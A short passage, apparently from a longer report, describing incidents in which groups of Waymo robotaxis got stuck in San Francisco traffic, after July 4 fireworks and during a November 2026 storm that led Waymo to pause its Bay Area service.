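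Large groups of cars have got stuck since then. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) described dozens of Waymo cars stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, including some that ran out of power. Waymo used a fallback sooner during a storm in November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at around 11 am. Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.
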